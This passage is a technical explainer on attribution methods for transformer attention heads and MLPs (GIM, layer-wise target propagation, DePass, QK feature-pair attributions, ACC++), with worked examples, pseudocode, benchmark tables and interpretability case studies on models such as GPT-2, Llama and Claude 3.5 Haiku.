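A higher temperature can also reverse the sign of a sensitivity. In the worked example with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, suppose token 3's value along the target were 0.8 instead of 0. Its ordinary sensitivity would be −0.018, which is correctly negative, since attending to it more would lower the total. At temperature 2 the sensitivity is +0.007, because the softer weights bring the average below 0.8. With GIM, a sensitivity is therefore no longer guaranteed to have the right sign for a change to a single score.

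### What GIM improves

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They used it to score the connections between components in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked connections, replaces the rest with activations from another prompt, and plots how much of the model's logit difference remains as the number of kept connections varies. Averaged over tasks and models, the area under this curve was 2.13 for GIM, 1.56 for the best version with Integrated Gradients, 0.93 for the ordinary gradient and 0.27 for a random ranking. Patching each connection individually did slightly better than GIM on IOI in GPT-2, scoring 2.30 against 2.24.

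A second measure ranks connections by the absolute size of their credits and scores circuits on how close they stay to the full model's behaviour, where lower is better. GIM and Integrated Gradients both scored 0.07, and the ordinary gradient scored 0.08. GIM's advantage on the first measure therefore probably comes largely from separating helpful connections from harmful ones.

They also ranked prompt tokens in seven instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on six datasets, covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. They measured comprehensiveness, the average fraction of the output lost as they replaced the top-ranked tokens with whitespace. AttnLRP, which they could run on five of the models, beat GIM on this measure in 9 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, lost in 17 and tied in 4. Integrated Gradients beat GIM on three datasets in Gemma-2 2B, two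 of them by only 0.01.

In tests that scored activations at each layer of three smaller models, GIM clearly outperformed the other methods in early layers, including the ordinary gradient and AtP's softmax correction. Integrated Gradients had a slight advantage in middle and late layers. The GIM paper suggests that GIM does better in early layers because models rely most on their early attention heads. Another possible reason is that a trace to an early layer passes through more softmaxes, each of which can hide some credit.

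To measure how much of this is due to the temperature, they removed one modification at a time and ranked the prompt tokens again. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), averaged over the six datasets.

| Model | Full GIM | Without temperature | Without fixed normalization | Without halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
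| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.33 |

The temperature makes the least difference in most of these models, and in Qwen-2.5 1.5B it makes the rankings worse. Removing it from that model improved comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets. Sufficiency, the corresponding test that removes the lowest-ranked tokens first, also improved on five of the six. The reason is unclear. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the same model's comprehensiveness was 0.62, 0.51, 0.64 and 0.48 at temperatures of 1, 2, 2.5 and 3, so its results may be unstable.

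These tests cover only tokens, where holding the normalization factors fixed and halving the gradient at products account for most of the gain over the ordinary gradient. Redundant attention might matter more when ranking heads or connections, but Edin and colleagues didn't repeat the removal test on the circuit benchmark. The benchmark results therefore support GIM as a whole but don't show that the temperature is responsible.

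### Should a redundant score get credit?

Edin and colleagues defend crediting redundant scores with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. The prisoner survives only if both soldiers are stopped, so testing them one at a time wrongly suggests that neither caused the death. In the same way, two tokens that supply the same content can both look unimportant even though the answer depends on the pair.

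Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the change in output when they replace only that component. By this definition, a redundant key has little importance, and its small gradient is roughly correct. An advantage of this definition is that it predicts the result of an experiment someone can run. If you want to change a model's behaviour by editing one key, a large GIM credit for a redundant key would mislead you, and patching that key would show that the credit was a false positive.

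This disagreement mostly concerns keys at individual positions. A query affects every score in its row, so replacing one query can remove both high scores at once. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, a query that made all three zero would lower the head's total by 0.32, while the ordinary slope predicts a drop of 0.04. The slope is therefore wrong even under the single-intervention definition, and recomputing the softmax for the patched query corrects the error.

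Much the same applies when we rank whole heads. Ablating an early head removes its output at every position, so it can change the keys of both redundant tokens at once. Kramár and colleagues instead treat each position as a separate component.

Edin and colleagues accept that the right choice depends on the question. If an upstream change affects several interacting scores, we need their joint effect. Otherwise, we need the individual effect. GIM always treats all of these scores as changing. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive, but they make it because there are so many paths that it is hard to tell which scores a change in an early layer will reach. For keys at individual positions, it is more informative to report both the effect of blocking the token alone and the effect of blocking it together with the tokens that duplicate it.

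### Telling the failures apart

Both numbers are available from the recorded run. Blocking a group of tokens G makes the softmax redistribute their weight among the rest, so

```
total after blocking G = (Σ_{k not in G} a_ik u_k) / (1 − Σ_{k in G} a_ik)
```

The rows to check first are those in which the head's total is large but every sensitivity is small. If one weight is above about 0.99 and blocking that token changes the total considerably, the row is saturated. If several tokens share the attention and blocking any one of them barely changes the total, the next test is to block those with similar values of u_j together. A large change then indicates redundancy.

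The cutoff that Edin and colleagues use for redundancy can mislead in models with a value bias, such as GPT-2, because the bias can raise the mean of u_j without changing its standard deviation. Two tokens with u_j values of 10 and 11 would count as redundant, although moving attention between them could change the logit by 1. Comparing the differences in u_j with the size of the effect you want to explain is safer.

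When paths cancel, their separate credits are large but the sum is small. In the earlier example, the absolute credits add up to 3.98 and the net credit is 0.02. Other symptoms are a credit that changes sign between similar prompts, or one that jumps when you set the gradient through a single later layer to zero. Raising the softmax temperature doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the opposing paths can still cancel.

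If every u_j in a row is close to zero, the head may be unimportant for this target. But u_j depends on the target t_i, which comes from the layers above, and a saturated or redundant head higher up can shrink t_i before it reaches this head. These checks should therefore start at the top layer and work down. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components that still rank low and use the results to estimate an upper bound on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

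## Running the procedure through a whole model and scoring every head

The rules so far carry a target through one attention layer. To trace a whole model, we apply them at every layer from top to bottom and add a rule for the MLP layers in between. Our example is layer-wise target propagation (LTP), the method of Jantsch and colleagues. *Dual Path Attribution*, by Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, describes the same method under an earlier name, so results labelled DPA also refer to LTP.

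### The algorithm

LTP runs the model once on the prompt and stores every layer's activations. A single pass back down through the layers then does the rest:

```
t_i ← 0 at every position i
t_last ← r_A ⊙ γ/σ
for each layer, from the last to the first:
    t_i ← t_i + (what returns through the MLP at i)
    score the layer's heads with t_i
    t_i ← t_i + Σ_heads (w_V · value + w_Q · query + w_K · key path) at i
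credit of token i = embedding_i · t_i
```

A Llama layer runs attention and then the MLP, so the backward trace goes through the MLP first. In Pythia, attention and the MLP read the same stream in parallel, so both receive the same t_i and we add the two results.

The t_i on the right of each update is the copy that passes down the residual connection. All the heads in a layer must use the same t_i. If the code updates t_i after each head, it credits heads later in the loop with feeding earlier ones, but heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't feed each other.

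The scaling factors σ stay at their recorded values, and the factor γ/σ now also applies to targets that return through an MLP's input matrices. The attention and MLP parts of a layer each have their own γ and σ. Qwen3 models also rescale each query and key, which adds another such factor to the query and key paths.

### The MLP layers

Each neuron in a Llama MLP layer multiplies a gate by a content signal. It computes two numbers from the rescaled stream, g = x w_G and m = x w_U, and adds SiLU(g) m w_D to the stream. SiLU(g) is g · sigmoid(g), which is near zero when g is very negative and near g when g is large. If b = w_D t measures how much the neuron's output vector adds along the target, the rules are

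```
neuron's credit        SiLU(g) m b
content-path target    SiLU(g) b w_U
gate-path target       sigmoid(g) m b w_G
```

The content path holds the gate fixed, much as the value path holds the attention weights fixed. The gate path holds the content fixed and replaces the SiLU curve with a straight line from the origin through the recorded point. The line's slope is SiLU(g)/g, which equals sigmoid(g). Each path alone would receive the neuron's full credit, so LTP weights each by 1/2, and no credit is lost in the MLP layer.

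The slope of the line can differ a lot from the slope of the curve. At g = 2, the line's slope is 0.88 and the curve's is 1.09. At g = −2, they are 0.12 and −0.09, so they give opposite signs for the effect of a small change. The line conserves credit, but predicting small changes correctly requires the curve's slope.

The gate formula in the main text of the LTP paper leaves out m, but the derivation in its appendix includes it. Without m, the credits don't sum to the correct total. GPT-2's neurons have no gate, so they need only one path with a weight of 1.

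### Scoring a head

A head adds its output to the stream before the MLP in the same layer reads it. The target for that output is therefore t_i after the MLP step and before the attention step. At each position, the dot product of the head's output with this target is S_i, which we already need for the score sensitivities, so scoring the heads adds almost nothing to the cost. The head's total credit is

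```
total credit = Σ_i (head output at i) t_i = Σ_i S_i
```

Path weights in higher layers affect this number because they help determine t_i. The head's own path weights don't affect it, since they only determine how much of the target passes on to the head's inputs.

A head that adds 2 at one position and subtracts 2 at another gets a total score of zero, so it helps to store the S_i for each position as well as the sum.

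Direct credit, by contrast, uses only the last position and the original target:

```
direct credit = (head output at the last position) (r_A ⊙ γ/σ)
```

The difference between total and direct credit is the credit that reaches the output through later layers. On the Alice and Bob prompt, some heads in GPT-2 small detect that a name has come up before and write this information at the second "Bob". That information gets no direct credit, because the final dot product uses only the last position. Even for heads in the top layer, total and direct credit usually differ, because that layer's MLP takes their output as input. The two are guaranteed to match only for neurons in the last MLP layer.

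### An earlier head in the worked example

In the worked example, the last position attends to three tokens and the head adds 0.9 along the target. Token 1 has the key (ln 6, 0), or about (1.79, 0). Suppose an earlier head wrote a component at token 1 that W_K turns into (0.5, 0), a bit more than a quarter of that key. Suppose also that this component adds nothing to token 1's value along the target.

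The earlier head's direct credit is zero because it wrote at token 1, not at the last position. Its value credit is zero by assumption. The target for token 1's key is (0.66, 0.66), so the head's key credit is 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33.

Removing the component lowers token 1's score from 1.79 to 1.29. The attention weights change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.48, 0.39 and 0.13. The head's total falls from 0.90 to 0.56, a loss of 0.34, which is close to the credit of 0.33. Direct attribution and a trace with frozen attention would both have missed this head.

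With LTP's default weights, however, the credit is only 0.08, because w_K is 1/4. An influence that passes through the keys of two successive attention layers is multiplied by 1/16. LTP's credits are therefore meant for ranking components, not for predicting how much the output will change when we remove one.

The ranking can also be misleading. Suppose another head adds 0.10 directly to the output and does nothing else. It receives credit through the residual connection with a weight of 1, so it ranks above the earlier head, even though removing it lowers the output by 0.10 and removing the earlier head lowers it by 0.34. To estimate the effect of removing a component, it is better to run a second backward pass with all path weights set to 1, though saturated or redundant attention can still make the estimate inaccurate.

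### Letting automatic differentiation do the work

Each LTP rule is an ordinary gradient with some factor held fixed or multiplied by a constant. Instead of writing the backward pass by hand, we can therefore make small changes to the forward pass and let PyTorch differentiate it:

```
q = w_Q * q + (1 - w_Q) * q.detach()      # likewise for k and v
gate = g * sigmoid(g).detach()
gate = 0.5 * gate + 0.5 * gate.detach()   # likewise for the content m
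x = h * gamma / sigma.detach()
```

Each right-hand side equals the original value, so these lines change the gradient but not the model's output. The first line, for example, multiplies the gradient passing back through the query by w_Q. A single backward call from the target logit then produces the effective targets, and PyTorch handles the rotations and the shared keys of grouped-query attention.

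The vector that enters the layer's output matrix has one slice per head. Each head's score, S_i, is the sum of the entries in its slice, each multiplied by its own gradient.

### Checking an implementation

To test an implementation, one can set every path weight to 1, including the two in the MLP, and freeze or approximate nothing. This requires using the true slope of SiLU instead of sigmoid(g) and including the derivative of the scaling factor σ. These settings are for testing, not for LTP itself. With them, the effective targets must equal the ordinary gradient of the target, and a mismatch reveals errors that still produce plausible credits, such as a missing rotation. Running the test on a small model in 64-bit precision keeps rounding errors from obscuring the comparison.

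The derivative of σ is awkward to write by hand, so we can leave it for last and first compare the results with the gradient of a model whose scaling factors are detached. If they disagree, we can find the first wrong step using Boué's table of the forward and backward pass of a single attention head, which lists one operation at a time. Boué also provides a small GPT-like network in PyTorch, with formulas for all of its gradients.

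The row-sum check on the score sensitivities applies here too, whatever the path weights.

A third check is to log the total credit at every depth, which is the sum over positions of the stream's dot product with its effective target:

```
total at this depth = Σ_i h_i t_i
```

At the top this equals the target logit. In a model without bias terms, such as Llama-3.1-8B, an MLP step must leave it unchanged, so a jump there points to a mistake in the gate rule or the scaling factor. With frozen attention (path weights of 1, 0 and 0), attention steps must leave it unchanged too. With the balanced weights, each attention step should change the total by

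```
½ Σ (G_i − S_i), summed over the layer's heads and all positions
```

where G_i = Σ_j d_ij s_ij, as before. For the single head in the worked example, this is ½ (0.56 − 0.90) = −0.17, the amount lost in the softmax. Logging the expected change next to the actual one separates this known loss from bugs. In a model with biases, we have to add the credit of the biases passed so far before comparing the totals.

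Jantsch and colleagues measured an average gap of 73% between token credits and the target logit on Known 1000, with a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points. Because the gap varies so little, an implementation that gives a very different one on the same model and prompts probably has an error.

### What it costs

Jantsch and colleagues compared the running times of LTP, activation patching and DePass (Hong and colleagues' forward method) on A100 GPUs. The table shows the time in seconds for each dataset.

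| Model | Dataset | Activation patching | DePass | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Known 1000 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SQuAD v2.0 | 5,371 | 5,452 | 129 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SQuAD v2.0 | 7,337 | 4,905 | 119 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SQuAD v2.0 | 9,604 | 10,809 | 171 |

LTP was 41 to 63 times faster than the other methods on SQuAD, but only two to three times faster on the short prompts of Known 1000. These ratios suggest that the test scored prompt tokens rather than heads or neurons. Patching roughly ten tokens one at a time takes about ten forward passes, while LTP needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which together usually take about as long as three forward passes. Patching each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take far longer, so LTP's advantage should be much larger for neurons.

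The LTP paper describes the compute required as O(1) in the number of components, meaning that it doesn't grow as we score more of them. Strictly speaking, each component still needs its own dot product, but these take very little time compared with running the model. The compute grows with prompt length, as it does for any method that runs the model.

LTP uses somewhat more memory than activation patching because it has to store activations from every layer. On SQuAD, its peak memory was 11% to 22% higher. Memory for the attention weights grows fastest as the prompt gets longer. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 2 GB for a 1,000-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, and four times as much for a prompt twice as long. A program can avoid storing them by recomputing each layer's attention weights from its queries and keys when the backward pass reaches that layer.

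### How DePass differs

DePass carries each piece of the stream forward separately, so it has to store a vector for every piece at every position. Splitting a 1,000-token prompt by token in Llama-3.1-8B gives a million vectors of 4,096 entries at each layer, which take up about 8 GB. The effective targets for the same prompt take up 8 MB. Hong and colleagues therefore process the pieces in batches, with fewer pieces per batch for long prompts.

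This probably explains why DePass was no faster than patching on SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B, although Hong and colleagues report that it is much faster than ablation. They used it to score the 11,008 neurons of one middle layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat in 7 seconds, compared with 321 seconds for removing the neurons one at a time. Scoring every neuron would mean repeating this for all 32 layers, which would take about four minutes, whereas one backward pass covers all the layers.

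The methods also treat MLP neurons differently. DePass divides each neuron's recorded output among the pieces using a softmax. If f is the vector of the neuron's input weights and x_p is a piece of the stream, then

```
share of piece p = exp(x_p · f) / Σ_r exp(x_r · f)
```

The shares sum to one, so the credits add up exactly to the logit. But a piece that contributes nothing to the neuron's input still gets a share, and the shares depend on how many pieces there are. Suppose a neuron's input is 3 and one piece supplies all of it. That piece gets 91% of the output if there are three pieces, but only 2% if there are a thousand.

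So we can't simply add DePass credits together. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the two tokens that make up "Catalonia" have credits of 6.16 and 1.27, which sum to 7.43. When they treat the whole word as one piece from the start, its credit is 6.38. For "Darrieux", the credits of the three tokens sum to 6.05, but the whole word gets 4.12. With LTP, the credit of two tokens together is always the sum of their separate credits.

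Hong and colleagues describe the softmax split as a heuristic and justify it by its results. On Known 1000 with Llama-2-7B-Chat, masking the top-ranked 10% of tokens changed the probability of the answer by 81% with the softmax split and by 59% with a linear one. The linear split would make DePass equivalent to a backward pass that freezes attention and uses the same MLP rule. With the softmax split, each piece's share depends on all the other pieces, so the layer has no fixed matrix for a backward pass to transpose.

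DePass leaves out the query and key paths partly because they would take too much computation. Each attention score is the product of a query and a key, so splitting both into 1,000 pieces would produce a million pairs per score. LTP avoids the pairs by holding the query fixed when it credits the key, and the key fixed when it credits the query. It therefore ignores the extra effect of changing both at once.

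Forward tracing with many target words helps most when we don't know which word to test. Hong and colleagues split the stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a part that identifies the language of the prompt and a part that doesn't. They carried both parts to the top of the model and read off the words that each made more likely. Given a question about the native language of the mathematician Thomas Stieltjes, the second part produced words like "Dutch" and "Holland" whether the prompt was in English, French or German. The first part mostly produced common words in the language of the prompt, such as "nicht" and "keine" in German. A backward trace could have tested "Dutch" only if someone had already thought of that word.

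### Why listing paths is so much harder

To learn which chain of heads carried a token's credit, we would have to list every chain, which is impractical. At each layer, a chain either follows the residual connection or passes through one of the heads, so GPT-2 small has 13 options in each of its 12 layers. That makes about 23 trillion (13¹²) chains, without counting MLP layers, the choice of token at each step, or the three paths through each head.

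The backward pass can add them up without listing them because chains that meet at a position share the rest of the calculation. In symbols, with A and B as two frozen layers, each of which also has a residual connection,

```
(1 + A)(1 + B) t = t + A t + B t + A B t
```

The right side has four terms and doubles in length with each extra layer, whereas the left side gains only one more step.

Chen and colleagues list chains, recording the components in each and whether the chain entered a head through its query, key or value. One of their chains for the IOI task starts at the second mention of the repeated name, passes through the first MLP layer, and reaches the last position through the value path of a head in layer 8. To keep the list manageable, they drop any branch whose credit falls below 0.001. A thousand chains with credits of 0.0005 each would therefore be missing from the list,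 even though they add up to 0.5. They calculate the token credits separately, without dropping anything.

Sorting chains by length is a compromise that takes less computation. In their Transformer Circuits Thread article, Elhage and colleagues do this by running the model several times with its recorded attention weights. In the first run, they save each head's output but add nothing to the stream, so only the embeddings reach the final scores. In each later run, they add the head outputs saved in the run before, which allows chains with one more head to contribute. The change in the model's prediction error from one run to the next shows how much chains of that length matter. In a two-layer model without MLPs, chains of two heads through the value path made little difference, although Elhage and colleagues suggest they could matter more in larger models.

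The same idea works in a backward trace. Instead of one target at each position, we keep a separate target for each number of heads passed through so far. Each time we trace a target back through a head, we add one to its count. GPT-2 small would need 13 targets per position, for chains of zero to twelve heads. Each earlier head then gets a separate credit for each chain length, which shows whether it affects the output through one later head or through several in a row.

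## Explaining why a head attended where it did

Tracing a target back through the queries and keys shows which earlier components led a head to attend where it did, but not what information in their outputs made the query match the key. For example, a head may attend to "Alice" because it is a name, because it has appeared only once, or because it comes before "and". To distinguish these possibilities, we can expand the attention score into contributions from named features.

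### The score as a sum of feature pairs

An attention score is the product of the streams at two positions, with the head's query and key matrices in between. If we write each stream as a sum of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. They use sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer, which describe the stream at position i as

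```
x_i = Σ_f z_if φ_f + b + e_i
```

Here φ_f is the direction of feature f, z_if is its activation at position i, b is the autoencoder's bias, and e_i is the error, the part of the stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With M = W_Q W_Kᵀ/√d_h, the score is

```
s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g z_if z_jg φ_f M φ_gᵀ        feature with feature
     + Σ_f z_if φ_f M (b + e_j)ᵀ           query features with key bias and error
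     + Σ_g z_jg (b + e_i) M φ_gᵀ           query bias and error with key features
     + (b + e_i) M (b + e_j)ᵀ              bias and error on both sides
```

The four lines add up exactly to the score. If the error terms are large, the named features don't explain the match. A large term between the query bias and a key feature means the head favors tokens with that feature regardless of what the attending position contains.

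Since x_i is the stream after rescaling, the directions, bias and error must first go through the same rescaling, with its factor held fixed. Rotary embeddings change M to W_Q R_{j−i} W_Kᵀ/√d_h, so how well two features match can depend on the distance between their positions.

With 100 active features at each position, the first line alone has 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. Each term takes little computation, but nobody can read a list that long for every head. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest.

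### Competition between positions

The expansion explains a token's attention score but not its attention weight, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. A pair that adds 2 to every score may be the largest term for the token we inspect, but it doesn't affect the weights.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can compute the terms, including negative ones, at every position, but they have to search by hand for the terms that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

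The softmax formula offers a partial remedy. Let T_ij be a pair's term in the score s_ij, which is zero wherever the key feature is absent. For small changes, the pair's contribution to the logarithm of the attention weight is

```
relative term at j = T_ij − Σ_k a_ik T_ik
```

Anything that adds the same amount to every score now cancels. The relative term can also be nonzero at a token that lacks the key feature. In the worked example, one pair of features adds 1.10 to token 2's score and nothing to the others. Its relative term is 0.77 at token 2 and −0.33 at token 1, where it is negative because the pair draws attention away from that token. Without the pair, token 1's attention weight would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

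### Weighting each pair by its effect on the output

A pair can raise a score without helping the output. To find its effect on the target, we multiply its term by the score sensitivity d_ij, the slope of the head's total with respect to that score:

```
credit of a feature pair at (i, j) = d_ij T_ij
```

In the worked example, the query comes from two features, A and B. Token 1's key comes from features P and R, and token 2's key comes from feature S.

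| Query feature | Key feature | Term in the score | Sensitivity | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P, at token 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| A | R, at token 1 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| B | S, at token 2 | 1.10 | −0.57 | −0.63 |

B and S add almost as much to their attention score as A and R add to theirs, but B and S lower the target output because they increase attention to a token whose value reduces it.

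A's two credits add up to 1.18, the same credit that the backward query target gives A. Likewise, the total for each key feature matches the credit from the backward key targets. The backward trace therefore computes the row and column totals of a table of feature pairs, and the expansion fills in the individual cells. Computing only the totals takes far less work, so it makes sense to use the trace to find the heads and positions that matter and then expand only their scores.

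Using relative terms in place of T_ij removes whatever a pair adds equally at all positions, without changing the sum over the row.

In a saturated head, the weighted credits are all close to zero, but the unweighted terms still show why the score is high. To measure a pair's importance there, we can subtract its terms from the scores, recompute the softmax, and see how much the head's total changes.

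### From a connection to the heads behind it

Kamath and colleagues choose which scores to expand by starting from an attribution graph. For each connection between an earlier feature f at position j and a later feature g at position i, they compute every head's share, or head loading:

```
share of head h = z_jf z_ig · a_ij φ_f W_V W_O φ_gᵀ
```

The weights and matrices belong to head h. This is the value-path credit a_ij u_j, restricted to one feature of the attended token, with the later feature as the target. The rest of the connection goes through the MLP layer or the residual connection.

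The formula works only if a single layer lies between the two features, so Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer. They tried putting features on attention outputs and replacing the attention layers, but both methods accumulated errors from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graph. They settled on autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer. However, this makes credits through MLP layers nonlinear, so they may apply only to the prompt at hand.

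### Aunt Sally

The frozen graphs left several cases unexplained, including why Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats "Sally" after the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The head loadings pointed to a small set of heads. Expanding their scores revealed matches both with name tokens in general and with names of aunts and uncles specifically.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads with the highest loadings. They reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only where those heads computed their attention scores, leaving the content they copied unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

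They had to change so many heads because later heads compensated by attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stopped. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many.

The first "Sally" position also has to contain the information that "Aunt" came before it. In the heads that move this information, a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title preceding a name" feature in the key. This explains why "Sally" attends to a title, but not why it would attend to the nearest one if there were several. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work.

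A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that one attention score can have several independent causes. When the model predicts "Sue" after the second "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Separately, the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the query and key match. The cross terms are weak, so ranking features individually would not show which query feature pairs with which key feature.

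The method also explained why the model answers "grand" (big) when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). Suppressing "opposite" features in the queries of the responsible heads made the model predict words like "peu" and "faible", which are closer to "petit". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect.

### Multiple choice

In the question about the end of the Second World War, options A, B and C were 1776, 1945 and 1865. The heads behind the answer "B" respond to a "correct answer" feature in the keys. The query bias matches this feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. A query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens the match.

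Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" feature on B's tokens, first with no other change and then while adding the feature to the tokens of A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism. They had less success explaining how the model recognizes 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war contribute, but large error terms obscured the remaining input that came from other tokens.

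A larger test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. In most cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option, but the heads that normally select that option no longer attended to it reliably.

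The expansion traced this to a negative term between a "refuse and redirect" feature in the query and "harm detection" features in the keys. In one of these heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. Suppressing the refusal feature in the queries of some middle-layer heads restored accuracy to 93%.

Results on the key side were less consistent. Suppressing harm detection on the correct option didn't reliably restore the answer, but adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. This addition lowers the wrong option's score, so more attention goes to the correct one. Anthropic suggests that several harm features may need to be suppressed together, and notes that error terms also interact with the refusal feature.

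Evidence from other models complicates the "correct answer" explanation. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, compares prompts that put the question before the options with prompts that put it after them. When the options come first, the model generally can't mark one as correct while reading it, because it hasn't seen the question yet. Even so, in three Llama 3 models, the set of heads responsible for 80% of the direct effect on the answer was nearly identical for the two formats.

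This shows that such a feature isn't necessary for multiple choice in general, but it doesn't rule out the mechanism in Claude. According to the post, the same heads could take part in two mechanisms. They might match a "correct answer" feature when one is available, and otherwise match the content of the question with that of an option. Expanding the scores of the Llama heads in both formats would be a more direct test.

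### Concordance and discordance heads

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's color and then compare it with the color in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, features at the color word received strong input from similar features at "banana", but the heads that carried this input differed.

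Concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. In the attention score, the term for "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key is positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. For "red" and "banana", the signs are reversed. The heads make this comparison when they compute the attention score, so a trace with frozen attention can't show it.

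On the yellow prompt, they suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the queries of both groups of heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even with moderate steering. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also changed the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect.

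Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, so one failure would be enough to reject it.

The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A feature at "23" for numbers five apart matched "5" positively in the concordance heads and negatively in the discordance heads, and the signs were reversed for "6". This is good evidence that the heads do more than check fruit colors, but a few examples aren't enough to establish how general their role is.

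### Finding signals in the query-key matrix

An autoencoder's features are only one way to divide the stream. The head's own weights suggest another, which doesn't require training anything. The singular value decomposition of W_Q W_Kᵀ writes the score as

```
s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (x_i p_k)(x_j n_k) / √d_h
```

where each p_k is a query direction, n_k is the key direction paired with it, and σ_k is the strength of the pair. A direction matches only its own partner, so there are no cross terms and at most d_h terms in all, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used these directions to trace communication between heads on the IOI task.

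In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella developed the idea into attention-causal communication (ACC). When a head attends to a token, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions, without which the head wouldn't have attended to it. To keep the problem linear, they replace the softmax with relative attention, which is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

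That substitute can give a badly wrong estimate of a component's importance. For example, a prompt might have 100 tokens, two with scores of 8 and the rest with scores of 0. One component adds 2 to both high scores, and another adds 2 to the first token's score only. Their contributions to the first token's relative attention are almost equal, at 1.98 and 2.00. But removing the first component lowers that token's attention weight from 0.49 to 0.45, while removing the second lowers it to 0.12.

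ACC++, the 2026 successor by Franco and colleagues, uses the real softmax. It treats every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate signal. It uses Integrated Gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats the procedure for the heads that supplied the removed signals. The method needs one forward pass of the model and no second prompt.

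The resulting circuits are much smaller than ACC's. For IOI, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. Most signals use a single direction. When Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals on IOI prompts, performance often changed measurably, even though the residual stream hardly changed.

A small circuit may omit some contributing components, however, because the procedure stops as soon as the attention weight is low enough. The procedure also explains the attention weight whether or not the attention helped the answer, since it uses the output only to choose the starting components. To rank signals by their effect on the answer, we would still have to weight them by how much the change in attention affects the target.

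Singular directions also lack labels, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts that activate it most. They then tested whether the description distinguished those texts from random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals from IOI prompts were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The method doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, and it uses a rule of thumb to set the threshold.

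In GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9 helps produce the correct name whether that name comes first or second in the opening pair, but it receives different signals in the two cases, a difference that a list of heads would miss. When the name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, as in the Alice and Bob prompt, the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure.

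### Testing for a feature chosen in advance

If we already have a feature in mind, we can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries and keys from many prompts and compute

```
ΔC = average of q_iᵀ k_j when the feature matches
   − average of q_iᵀ k_j when it does not
```

If the two groups differ only in the chosen feature, ΔC isolates that feature's effect. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then shows how many dimensions the feature occupies and which directions encode it in the queries and keys. The method requires no training, but someone has to design the contrast and write the prompts, typically two or three thousand.

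In small attention heads trained on an artificial task, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions as long as the features fit in the head. When they didn't fit, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the method failed to separate them.

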